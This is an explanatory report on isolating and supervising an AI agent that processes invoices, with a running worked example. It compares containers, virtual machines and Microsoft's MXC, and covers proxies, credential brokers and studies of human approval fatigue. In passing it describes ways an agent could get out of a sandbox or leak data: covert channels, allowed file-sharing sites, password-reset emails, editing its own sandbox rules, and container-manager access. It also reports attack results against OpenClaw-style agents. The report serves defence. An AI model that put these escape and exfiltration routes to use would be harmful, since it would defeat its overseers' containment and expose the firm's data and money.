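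The virtual machine monitor is the program that answers these block requests. It runs on the host and imitates the guest's disk, network card and other devices, so a flaw in it could give an attacker whatever access it has to the host. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code in its cloud, therefore imitates very few devices, and Amazon supplies a companion program that confines the monitor with namespaces and a system-call filter. QEMU, an older and much larger monitor, has a stripped-down mode modelled on Firecracker. According to QEMU's *microvm Machine Type*, this mode is for short-lived guests and omits two standard interfaces that ordinary PCs use to find and manage their hardware. Kata Containers puts a small virtual machine around a container or pod, so a firm can keep its container tools without sharing the host's kernel with the agent.

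Some designs shrink the guest as well. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Nanvix* (2026) explains that designers have traditionally had to pick two of hardware-level security, very fast starts and broad compatibility. Its Nanvix guest system supports just over 150 standard system calls, enough for many Python and JavaScript programs. Microsoft built it for brief cloud jobs, so it would not suit an invoice agent that needs a desktop and a browser for hours.

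### Full virtual machines and separate computers

A full virtual machine can run an unmodified Windows or Linux desktop, with a virtual screen, keyboard and mouse, and often sound and USB ports. This compatibility is the main reason to choose one. Its larger size does not make it safer than a micro virtual machine, because both rely on the same processor features and the full machine usually needs more device-imitating code on the host, where any flaw matters most.

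*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that gives each sandbox its own virtual machine, with a private file system and a separate network, and destroys the whole environment when the session ends. All traffic between the sandbox and the people and programs using it passes through one gateway. Alibaba takes responsibility for the isolation but leaves the customer to protect the agent against prompt injection.

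A separate physical computer shares no kernel, virtual machine monitor or processor with the machines the firm wants to protect. Its own operating system handles every file request, and an attacker who takes over the whole computer still has to cross the network to reach anything else. The computer and the protected machines still share the network, any management equipment that can restart or reinstall the computer remotely, and any password that works on both. A flaw in the management equipment is a particular problem because the operator relies on that equipment to stop the computer remotely.

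A rented cloud desktop gives much the same separation from the user's own machine. Microsoft sells one called Windows 365 for Agents and describes it as disposable. But the rented desktop is still a virtual machine, so the customer has to trust the provider's hypervisor and staff.

Researchers have found ways to escape all of these levels, from restricted processes and containers to gVisor and virtual machines, and vendors have had to fix the flaws. Processors have also had flaws, such as Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, which could let a program read memory that the hardware should have kept from it. An attacker usually needs rarer flaws, or more of them, to escape a stronger level, but the operator still has to install updates promptly.

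### What the separation costs

In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) measured the overhead of their monitor and of QEMU on the same machine. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes, reports the documented figures for Nanvix in a newer Microsoft product. The figures for fcvm, a small open-source tool that runs containers inside virtual machines, come from its developer.

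| System | Time to start | Memory | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Under 125 milliseconds | About 3 MB beyond the guest's own | Amazon server with 48 cores and 384 GB of memory; minimal Linux guest |
| QEMU | Not comparable | About 131 MB beyond the guest's own | The same server |
| Nanvix | About 100 milliseconds | About 100 MB | Timed from launch to the first guest code; the fast start needs a saved state available only on Windows |
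| fcvm | 3.1 seconds, or 0.54 seconds from a saved state | About 512 MB shared by 50 copies of a 512 MB guest | Amazon server with ARM processors; includes a container |

The Firecracker and Nanvix start times are for tiny guests. A Windows desktop with a browser takes much longer to start and needs several gigabytes of memory whichever monitor runs it, so the monitor's own 3 MB or 131 MB hardly matters. That overhead is significant for a cloud company running thousands of small guests on each server.

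How much a virtual machine slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. Agache and colleagues found that a Firecracker virtual machine could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. That limit would slow a busy database, but an agent that clicks through a website every few seconds would not come near it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

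Several of these levels are now available in one product. Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, lets a developer write a single file of rules covering folders, network access and parts of the user interface, such as the clipboard. MXC then translates the rules for whichever isolation method the developer has chosen. Microsoft announced it as a preview on 2 June 2026 and released a stable version on 7 October. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, it offers four types of container:

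- **Process containers** restrict individual programs on Windows, macOS and Linux.
- **Session containers** give the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard.
- **Linux containers** run Linux tools on a Windows machine.
- **Micro virtual machines** use hardware virtualization for riskier work and are still experimental.

A session container seems well suited to an invoice agent on an office PC. The bookkeeper can keep working on her own desktop while the agent uses another, and the agent can't read a password that she copies to her clipboard. Microsoft records the agent's actions under a separate identity, so an investigator can tell them from hers. But both desktops run on the same Windows kernel, and a serious kernel flaw could expose her files.

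Microsoft warned users of the June preview not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. Some of the rules MXC generated were too permissive, and InfoQ (2026) reported that filtering of outgoing network traffic did not work. Researchers at Origin read the source code that month and counted ten isolation methods, many available only through an experimental setting. They described how the isolation was built but made no claim about whether it would be effective.

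Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. Some early gaps had closed by then. For example, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that Windows process containers now enforce lists of forbidden folders. But it also says that no isolation method changed when Microsoft removed the warning. It recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than against a determined attacker, which seems sensible, at least for the process containers. MXC can enforce only what each operating system supports, and at the stable release macOS supported the least.

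If the developer of the invoice agent writes the rules, the IT department has to trust the developer's choices. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported on 9 October that administrators would "soon" be able to manage process containers centrally through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. NexPanamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera» con nuevos agentes* reports that at the Ignite conference in November, Microsoft presented MXC together with agent identities and company policies that apply on each device.

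### Settings that undo the isolation

An operator can choose a strong level of isolation and then undermine it with one convenient setting, probably most often a shared folder. If the IT department shares a host folder with the guest so that the agent can read invoices, any change the agent makes in that folder is made on the host. Sharing the administrator's whole home folder would also give the agent any passwords saved there. If the shared folder contains a script that the host runs every night, an agent that can edit the script can run its own commands on the host. It is safer to copy the month's invoices into the guest and collect the results from a separate folder whose contents the host never runs.

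A privileged container is one whose operator has switched off most of the restrictions, often to get particular hardware or software to work. It can access the host's devices, and a program with administrator rights inside it has roughly the powers of an administrator on the host. This is dangerous partly because the namespaces still make the container look like a sandbox.

Access to the container manager, the program that creates containers, has a similar effect. The manager often runs with administrator rights on the host, and developers sometimes connect a coding agent to it so that the agent can build and test its own containers. The agent can then use the manager to create a container with no meaningful restrictions. A firm that needs this feature can give the agent a separate manager inside a virtual machine, where the agent can take over at most the guest.

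Some agents can edit the rules of their own sandbox. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw-style agents can extend themselves by modifying their own code, and a settings file in the agent's working folder is no harder to change. Even if the change doesn't affect the current session, the next one may load it. To be tamper-proof, the rules must be writable only from an account that the agent doesn't hold.

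GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose local sandbox uses MXC, presents these choices to ordinary users. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* explains that users can grant access to extra folders or turn the sandbox off, though an employer can control some or all of the settings. Users might not expect that allowing access to the local network, which a certain password-handling feature requires, also opens access to other private network addresses. When GitHub (2026) introduced the sandbox in June, it covered only the shell commands that Copilot started, though a user might have taken "sandbox" to mean that it covered everything Copilot did.

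Test modes also deserve suspicion. MXC's learning mode blocks forbidden actions and records them, while its permissive mode records them but allows them, which helps developers find out what a program needs. If somebody forgets to switch permissive mode off before the invoice run, the agent could open the salary spreadsheet, and MXC would only record it. MXC's audit mode turns the sandbox off for that run, so Microsoft tells developers never to use it with untrusted code.

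### Snapshots and resets

A disposable sandbox starts from a clean copy and is deleted after the job. Deleting it removes any malicious program the agent downloaded, any scheduled task it created and any misleading note an attacker left for the next run. It also removes evidence, so if the IT department suspects a problem, it should save a copy of the sandbox first.

A snapshot saves a running guest so that the host can restore it later. According to Firecracker's documentation, a snapshot contains the guest's memory and the state of its emulated hardware, such as the processor and devices. The original guest continues after a short delay. The operator must manage the virtual disk separately and make sure the saved disk matches the saved memory. Network connections may not survive a restore, so the browser might have to reconnect to the accounting site.

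Suppose the IT department takes a snapshot of the agent's virtual machine at 9:00. At 9:40 the agent submits a payment, and at 9:45 the desktop freezes, so somebody restores the snapshot. The desktop returns to its 9:00 state, but the accounting site still has the payment. If the agent recorded the payment only in a spreadsheet on the virtual machine, that record is lost, and the agent may pay the supplier again unless someone checks the site first.

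If the harness runs outside the guest, the model still receives the history of everything it did up to 9:45, but its screenshots show the desktop as it was at 9:00. The operator would do better to start a new conversation and tell the model which payments have gone through.

A reset also can't undo effects outside the guest, such as a sent email, a stolen password or a change to a shared folder. If somebody took the snapshot after the attack began, restoring it can bring the problem back. For routine work, starting a fresh desktop from a tested image is safer than resuming a saved session.

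### Choosing a level for the invoice agent

The invoice agent opens strangers' documents in a browser and a PDF reader, and it works for a firm whose money an attacker could try to steal. A hostile document could exploit a flaw in the PDF reader as well as fool the model, which is a good reason for the agent not to share the host's kernel. The agent also needs an ordinary desktop, which rules out the smallest virtual machines. A full virtual machine, created for each monthly run and deleted afterwards, is the sensible choice. It should have no shared folders, and the harness and activity log should be outside it.

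Running the agent in a separate desktop adds little time or expense. If the agent processes 300 invoices with ten actions each, and each action takes three seconds including the wait for the model, the run lasts two and a half hours. A desktop that takes a minute to start adds less than 1% to that. It might use 8 GB of memory for an afternoon, which would cost a few dollars at most on a rented machine. Staff time will probably cost more, because somebody has to keep the desktop image up to date and copy files in and out.

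A container would save some memory and a minute of waiting once a month, which doesn't justify opening a stranger's PDF in an environment that shares the host's kernel. Containers make more sense for a firm that runs thousands of short jobs a day, though running each job in its own micro virtual machine may also be practical. If a firm's only available server also holds the payroll, it should rent a machine elsewhere or buy a cheap separate one, because a single flaw in the virtual machine monitor could expose the payroll data.

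Even running the agent on a computer in a separate building wouldn't stop it from paying the wrong supplier through the accounting site, so the firm still needs the draft-only login.

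## What passes between the sandbox and the outside

The invoice agent can't work from a sealed machine because it has to receive invoices, connect to the accounting website and return its results. OpenAI's recipe for an isolated desktop is nearly sealed, with no access to external websites, other containers or the host's network. For tasks on the internet, OpenAI tells developers to allow only the sites the task requires.

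Anthropic describes this approach as supervising what an agent can do rather than what it does. The company has put most of its containment effort into such boundaries and reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there. A request can leave the sandbox through several kinds of opening, and a sound rule for one opening can fail because of another.

### The confinement problem

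Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. He assumed that the customer had already prevented all unauthorised access. The program could still do its job badly, which would produce wrong results the customer could see, or it could leak the data it had been given, which would usually leave no evidence. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. In the invoice run, the firm is the customer, and the data might go to an attacker who has planted instructions in an invoice.

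Some of Lampson's leaks use storage, such as a file that the program writes and an outsider reads later. Others use a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to see and in which the program could encode data. The invoice agent's equivalent is the payment reference, a short text that reaches the supplier. Lampson's remedy, masking, is to let the customer decide what goes into such a channel. If the accounting software fills in the reference from its own records, the agent has almost nothing to write.

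A covert channel sends information through something that nobody intended to carry it. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the processor while another program on the same machine measures the slowdown. A timing channel, as Shmatikov defines it in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Lampson noted that even a faint, noisy effect can carry a message reliably if the sender encodes it well, though perhaps very slowly. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a cheaper alternative to closing it. Such a limit protects large files much better than short secrets. At one bit a second, 10 MB of scanned invoices would take two and a half years to get out, but a 16-character password (128 bits, at eight bits a character) would take about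 two minutes.

His simplest rule for preventing leaks was total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program, including the operating system. He called this "quite impractical", because even reading a disk or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. So a seller who promises complete isolation for a guest on a shared host is promising too much. The seller would be more believable if they named the channels the product closes and estimated how much could pass through the rest. The invoice firm needn't worry much about leaks through processor load, since it has much larger channels to deal with first.

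Lampson's more practical rule was transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too. Many indirect routes out of a sandbox exist because somebody has broken this rule. Lampson also required a confined program to retain no information between runs. Deleting the guest each month achieves that, unless the firm saves the agent's notes for the next run.

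### Network connections

When the agent clicks a link to a supplier's portal, the browser in the virtual machine tries to open a connection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes one arrangement in which the virtual machine has no external network interface and can connect only to a proxy, a program on the host that forwards requests. The proxy keeps a log and forwards the request only if the portal's domain is on an allowlist. Blocking everything that isn't on the list is called default-deny networking.

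The proxy needs to be outside the guest because an agent with administrator rights could switch off a firewall inside it. Ordinary software can also bypass a rule inside the guest by accident, because some programs ignore the guest's proxy setting and try to connect directly. These connections fail if the guest has no route out except through the proxy. In a rented cloud, the operator can add a second barrier, a cloud firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. Rules inside the guest are still useful because they can catch mistakes early and give the agent a clear error message.

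An allowlist limits where an agent can send data, but often doesn't limit what it sends. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can identify only the site the agent is contacting. Anthropic warns that the network filter in Claude Code, its coding agent, restricts domains without otherwise inspecting the traffic. If the firm allows a file-sharing site because one supplier posts invoices there, the agent could upload the firm's records to a stranger's account on the same site.

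A narrower rule helps, and GitHub lets administrators of its Copilot agent allow one section of a website instead of the whole domain, which would include every subdomain. But a proxy can check the section or the content of an encrypted request only if it decrypts the traffic, which requires the guest to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy then has access to every password and document that passes through it, so the firm has to protect the proxy as carefully as the records themselves.

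Name lookups need a check as well. Before connecting to a website, a computer normally requests the site's numerical address from a name server. That request sends information out of the sandbox, even if the proxy then refuses the connection. The operator can avoid this by having the proxy do the lookups, and only for approved names.

### Files and the clipboard

Copying the month's invoices into the guest protects the firm's other files only if no other files are copied with them. Anthropic's guide lists settings files, cloud credentials and plain-text password files that an operator could expose even with read-only access.

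To send work out of the sandbox, the agent saves a list of draft payments, which the host collects and the accounting software imports. The firm's books change only at the import, so that is the best place for a check. The software can reject a payment to an unknown supplier, or to an account number that differs from the one on file. For larger sets of changes, Anthropic suggests an overlay, which keeps the agent's edits in a separate layer until somebody applies or discards them.

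A rule that stops the agent from running programs on the host can fail if a trusted program there follows instructions in a file the agent wrote. Settings files are a common example. InfoQ (2026) describes a case where a file in a code project could define a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user has decided whether to trust the project.

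File rules and network rules also depend on each other. According to Anthropic, as reported by InfoQ (2025), a compromised agent could send out login keys it finds in files if there is no network isolation, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there is no file isolation.

Remote-desktop software often shares the clipboard between the user's computer and the guest, so the agent may be able to read a password that the bookkeeper copies on her own desktop. The agent could also replace a bank account number after she copies it and before she pastes it. The IT department can turn off sharing in the remote-desktop software on her computer. Allowing text to pass only from the guest to her computer protects her password but not the account number.

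### Credentials and brokers

If the guest holds the password to the accounting site, any program the agent runs there may be able to read it and send it elsewhere. A broker outside the guest avoids this. The agent requests, say, the list of unpaid invoices without supplying a password, and the broker checks the destination, adds the password and forwards the request. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the model and its container receive only a placeholder and the proxy uses the real secret only for approved destinations.

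Anthropic argues that credentials cannot be stolen from a sandbox that never contained them, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model finding a "creative" path (quoted in Willison, 2026). One of the company's own tests, described by InfoQ, supports this. A phishing attack tricked an employee into asking Claude Code to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The request looked plausible, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. A check on who gave the instruction would have let it through, because it came from a genuine user.

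OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read any secret the operator copies into the sandbox, even if the original is stored safely elsewhere. One key has to be in the sandbox because the program that connects it to OpenAI's service uses that key. To limit the damage if the key is exposed, OpenAI makes it work only for connecting environments.

A broker hides the password from the agent, but the agent can still use the access it gives. If the broker adds the login to every request for the accounting site, the agent can approve payments. The broker should therefore check the action as well as the destination, and forward a request to draft a payment but not a request to approve a payment. This is easier when the site offers an API. When an agent uses an ordinary web page, the site normally gives the browser a session token after sign-in. The token is then inside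 the guest, so the limits on the account itself become more important.

An agent with access to email can get around a good broker. If it collects invoices from the same inbox that receives the accounting site's password-reset messages, it can request a reset and read the message. The firm should receive invoices in an inbox that can't be used to recover any account.

### Software packages, tools and other agents

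An agent that can't read an unusual PDF might try to install a program that can. The installer in the guest downloads the program from a package registry, a public store of software, and then runs code from the downloaded package. GitHub's Copilot agent has a recommended allowlist, on by default, that includes the registries for many common programming languages. This is sensible for a coding agent, but a registry can deliver malicious code, and many public registries also accept uploads.

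Some firms block the registries and run an internal server that fetches packages for the guests. If that server will fetch from any address, the agent can use it to reach the open internet. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The server should offer only approved packages, in fixed versions, and accept no uploads. The invoice agent does not need this server if the IT department installs the PDF reader in the desktop image.

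Many agents also reach outside services through tools, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model calls a tool by name, such as one that looks up a supplier, and a separate program does the work. OpenAI distinguishes between tools that connect from the customer's own environment and remote tools that connect from OpenAI's service. Traffic to a remote tool never passes through the customer's proxy, so the proxy can't block it. Requests need to be checked both where the harness or service decides to call the tool and where the tool acts. A supplier lookup tool should accept only a supplier number, because a tool that accepts any web address gives the agent another way onto the internet.

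GitHub's firewall for the Copilot agent covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't apply to MCP servers or to the setup steps that run beforehand. GitHub tells customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution.

The invoice agent might also write a summary for a second agent that sends emails to suppliers. Records can then leak even if both agents follow their own rules, because the first has the records but no email, and the second has email and receives the records in the summary. The summary can also carry a hostile instruction from an invoice. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the firm should confine the two agents as if they were one. A fixed form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount is safer than free text, and a program outside both sandboxes can check it. The agents should not share a folder or notes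 file, since that would let them bypass the form.

### Systems that check only some effects

Pirch and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's designers protect some of these openings but not others. They ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and each of three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, Nanobot is a deliberately small alternative, and NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a container with a network filter.

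Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean snapshot before every attack. They monitored the machine's kernel to see whether the forbidden effect really happened, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Successful attacks on | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool commands (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
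| Separation between users, add-ons and memory (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |
| Attacks that did not apply | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Of the four agents tested, only NemoClaw refused to fetch a page from an arbitrary web address. But all four sent an unsolicited message to another person's chat account. NemoClaw's filter presumably had to allow the chat service, because users talk to the agent there. All four also revealed one user's secret to another user. Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated".

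The totals are only a rough guide, since extracting the agent's standing instructions counts the same as rewriting its code. They also depend on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5, although the researchers didn't adapt those attacks to GPT-5.5, and more might have succeeded if they had. For IronClaw the number fell only from 7 to 6. A more careful model can evidently make up for some missing checks, but the firm can't count on that.

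### Permissions for the invoice agent

For the invoice run, the firm could set these permissions:

| Resource | Permission | Where the firm enforces it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Read-only copy of this month's files | Host | A doctored invoice misleads the agent |
| Results folder | Write; the host never runs the contents | Host and import check | A plausible error passes the check |
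| Network | Accounting site only | Proxy on the host, plus an outer firewall | The agent puts private data in a field on the site |
| Accounting login | Create drafts for existing suppliers | Accounting site, and a broker if the site supports one | Somebody approves a bad draft without reading it |
| Clipboard | Off | Remote-desktop software | The bookkeeper retypes a wrong number from the screen |
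| Software packages | None; the image has what the agent needs | Proxy | A flaw in the installed PDF reader |
| Supplier lookup tool | Search by supplier number | Tool's server | The agent looks up suppliers it has no need to see |
| Other agents | Fixed form only | Program outside both sandboxes | A wrong amount in a valid form |
| Model | Screenshots and text | Harness, and the contract with the provider | The provider receives the firm's invoices |

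The last row describes an opening that remains even under a strict network rule for the guest. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, it sends each screenshot to the model provider, including anything private on the screen.

The accounting login is the most dangerous permission if the firm loosens it. Suppose the bookkeeper tires of approving small payments, and the firm lets the agent pay anything up to $500. An attacker sends 20 invoices for $450 each, which seem to come from an existing supplier but show a new bank account. The agent pays all of them without leaving its sandbox, and the firm loses $9,000. The payments go through because the site is on the proxy's approved list, the login is valid and every amount is under the limit.

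This is Lampson's other kind of harm, a program that does its job badly, and he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The payments will be in the records, but the money may be gone by the time somebody looks. Business rules help more than isolation here. If the accounting site pays only to account numbers already on file, and the agent can't edit those, all 20 payments fail. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after four payments, totaling $1,800, and would also limit losses from mistakes nobody had foreseen.

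### Isolation and usefulness

Restricting an agent's permissions also limits what it can do. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee, but that developers can't always use it where an AI system must act directly in the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names trade-offs between capability and security, along with immature safety practices, as causes of incidents with AI agents. People who want an agent to do more will be tempted to give it access to more sites and folders.

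Isolation can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic argues that clear boundaries let Claude Code run safe commands without asking permission each time, which leaves users with fewer prompts to approve carelessly. This works well for jobs that stay mostly inside the sandbox, such as writing code or matching invoices to purchase orders, but less well for jobs whose whole purpose is an outside effect, such as making a payment.

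In the invoice run, the firm can let the agent read, compare and draft all afternoon without interruption, then have it submit the drafts through one restricted channel. The added work is fairly easy to estimate. If five of the 300 invoices need a supplier portal that isn't on the allowlist, and the IT department takes four minutes to check and add each one, the restriction adds 20 minutes of work in the first month and less after that. Very few firms would save enough time by giving the agent access to the whole internet to justify the risk.

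An agent that looks for new suppliers is a harder case, because it may need hundreds of websites that nobody can list in advance. The firm can let it read widely if the sandbox contains no invoices, logins or other private data. Where possible, the firm should still block the agent from posting on other people's sites. A person should check the findings before they go to the invoice agent, since text from the open web can contain the same hostile instructions as a doctored invoice.

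## How a person watches an AI's session and takes it over

After the invoice agent's permissions are set, the bookkeeper still has to approve its drafts and handle any problems the limits don't catch, which may mean taking control of the mouse. How well she does this depends on what the software shows her and how closely she watches.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined what such software offers. They studied 22 publicly available agent systems, took screenshots of the controls and grouped them into six patterns:

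- **Visible thoughts, plans and actions.** The user can follow the agent step by step, live or afterwards.
- **Control transfer.** The user can interrupt the agent or take over its workspace.
- **Watch mode.** The agent works on sensitive sites only under the user's direct supervision.
- **Custom rules.** The user decides which actions need approval.
- **Editable memory.** The user can inspect and correct what the agent has stored about her.
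- **Visible sandboxes.** The screen shows that the agent is working in isolation and, ideally, whether the isolation is holding.

Feng and colleagues proposed that regulators require these patterns, starting with those that developers have least reason to add voluntarily. They gave the example of an indicator that shows the sandbox's condition. Many systems showed that the agent was in a sandbox, but few showed the sandbox's age, signs of a leak, or anything else about its condition. A poor indicator could reassure people about a sandbox that had already failed. The indicator should come from the host, as should the activity log.

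### Live views and logs

A live view streams the agent's desktop to the bookkeeper's screen. This works well when the agent clicks, but many newer agents write short programs instead, and the desktop may show little while a program runs. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a test in which the model wrote a 64-line program to update the status of 29 sales leads. Before each program runs, the harness can show the user a short statement of its purpose. The statement is much easier to read than the code, but the model writes it, so a deceived model may write a misleading one. Feng and colleagues similarly caution that displayed reasoning may not match the process that led to the action.

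A log of what the harness did is better evidence, though a long log is hard to use. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) is about consequential choices that agents make during long jobs without pointing them out to the user, such as assumptions that fill gaps in the instructions. The invoice agent might wrongly decide that two suppliers with similar names are the same company. The log would contain every click that resulted, but a reader might not recognise any entry as the mistake.

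*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface for people who run several long jobs at once. Each agent appears as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Each desk gives access to the agent's activity feed, timeline, terminal output and the files produced so far. A typed message interrupts the agent's current turn and redirects it, whereas a change to the task description takes effect only after the turn ends.

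Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. The study was small and did not test live human steering, which Zhao and colleagues left for later.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a second model that checks an idle agent's work against the task and sends it back if something is missing. In one test, a single check raised the completion rate of a small model from 44% to 78%. The scoring program only checked whether the agent had produced the 15 required files, so the test doesn't show whether the manager would detect a wrong account number in one of them.

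### Approval requests

In an approval request, the harness pauses an action, shows it to the user and proceeds only if she agrees. Until August 2026, Claude Code did this by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when a request needs some thought.

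Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses an automated check instead of prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands. Human review would have added little, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed.

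Anthropic was studying its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an engineer changing an employer's database. Even if real users were three times as careful, though, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands. Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still misses 11%. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

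Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey can't establish why, but it gives little reason to think that warning people about incidents will make them more careful.

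*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a script looks routine regardless of what the script does.

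The bookkeeper could decide on a request to "pay $4,180 to this supplier, at an account that differs from the one on file", but not on a request to "click at 512, 742". The software should take the payment details from the accounting records and the pending payment rather than from the agent's description, which could repeat an attacker's claim that somebody has already checked the account.

Watch mode requires the user to be present rather than to make a series of decisions. Feng and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent require direct supervision on sensitive sites such as banking or email, and stop taking regular screenshots there. Watch mode interrupts the work if it comes on too often, and offers no protection if it fails to recognise a sensitive page. Feng and colleagues compare it to Tesla's driving software, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel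 but can't guarantee that they are paying attention.

### Why a person watching misses errors

Sheridan and Hennessy counted monitoring and intervening among the supervisor's functions. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explained why automation makes both harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to intervene well. Later research on automation complacency found that people monitor reliable systems less closely, and that high levels of automation can leave them unable to understand what the system is doing.

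If the invoice agent gets 299 invoices out of 300 right, the bookkeeper has little reason to look closely at any one of them. After a year of this, she may be out of practice at matching invoices herself. When the agent fails, she has to work out what it was doing and then do an unfamiliar job, possibly in a hurry.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, and the agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was right, in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had an error that the check didn't catch. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed the errors it didn't catch in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed such an error and gave a rating.

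People who caught a silent error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Programming skill helped people catch these errors, but experience with AI agents apparently didn't. A visible failure seems to have made people more alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though that sample is very small.

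The same thing seems to happen over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-submitted code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The study bases its conclusions on how people reviewed the code, not on how many errors they let through, so some of the extra approvals may have reflected justified trust.

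Asking people to concentrate harder is unlikely to work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, but current interfaces don't support this work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

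*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and assumes that every request uses some of it. It compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second may be less safe than it looks, because its routine requests use up attention that the dangerous one needs. The argument rests on modelling rather than a study of people, but the arithmetic of the invoice run supports it. If the bookkeeper spends 30 seconds on each of the 300 drafts, she needs two and a half hours, as long as the agent's whole run. If the accounting software picks out six drafts with unusual amounts or changed details, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour. She should also check a few of the others at random, in case the software's rules miss something.

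Starting before the run can also improve supervision. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it and review the results. Before the agent changes any drafts, a bookkeeper could ask for its plan and see that it includes merging two suppliers.

### When the agent or a monitor asks for help

Some agents reduce the need for constant watching by stopping when they are unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation.

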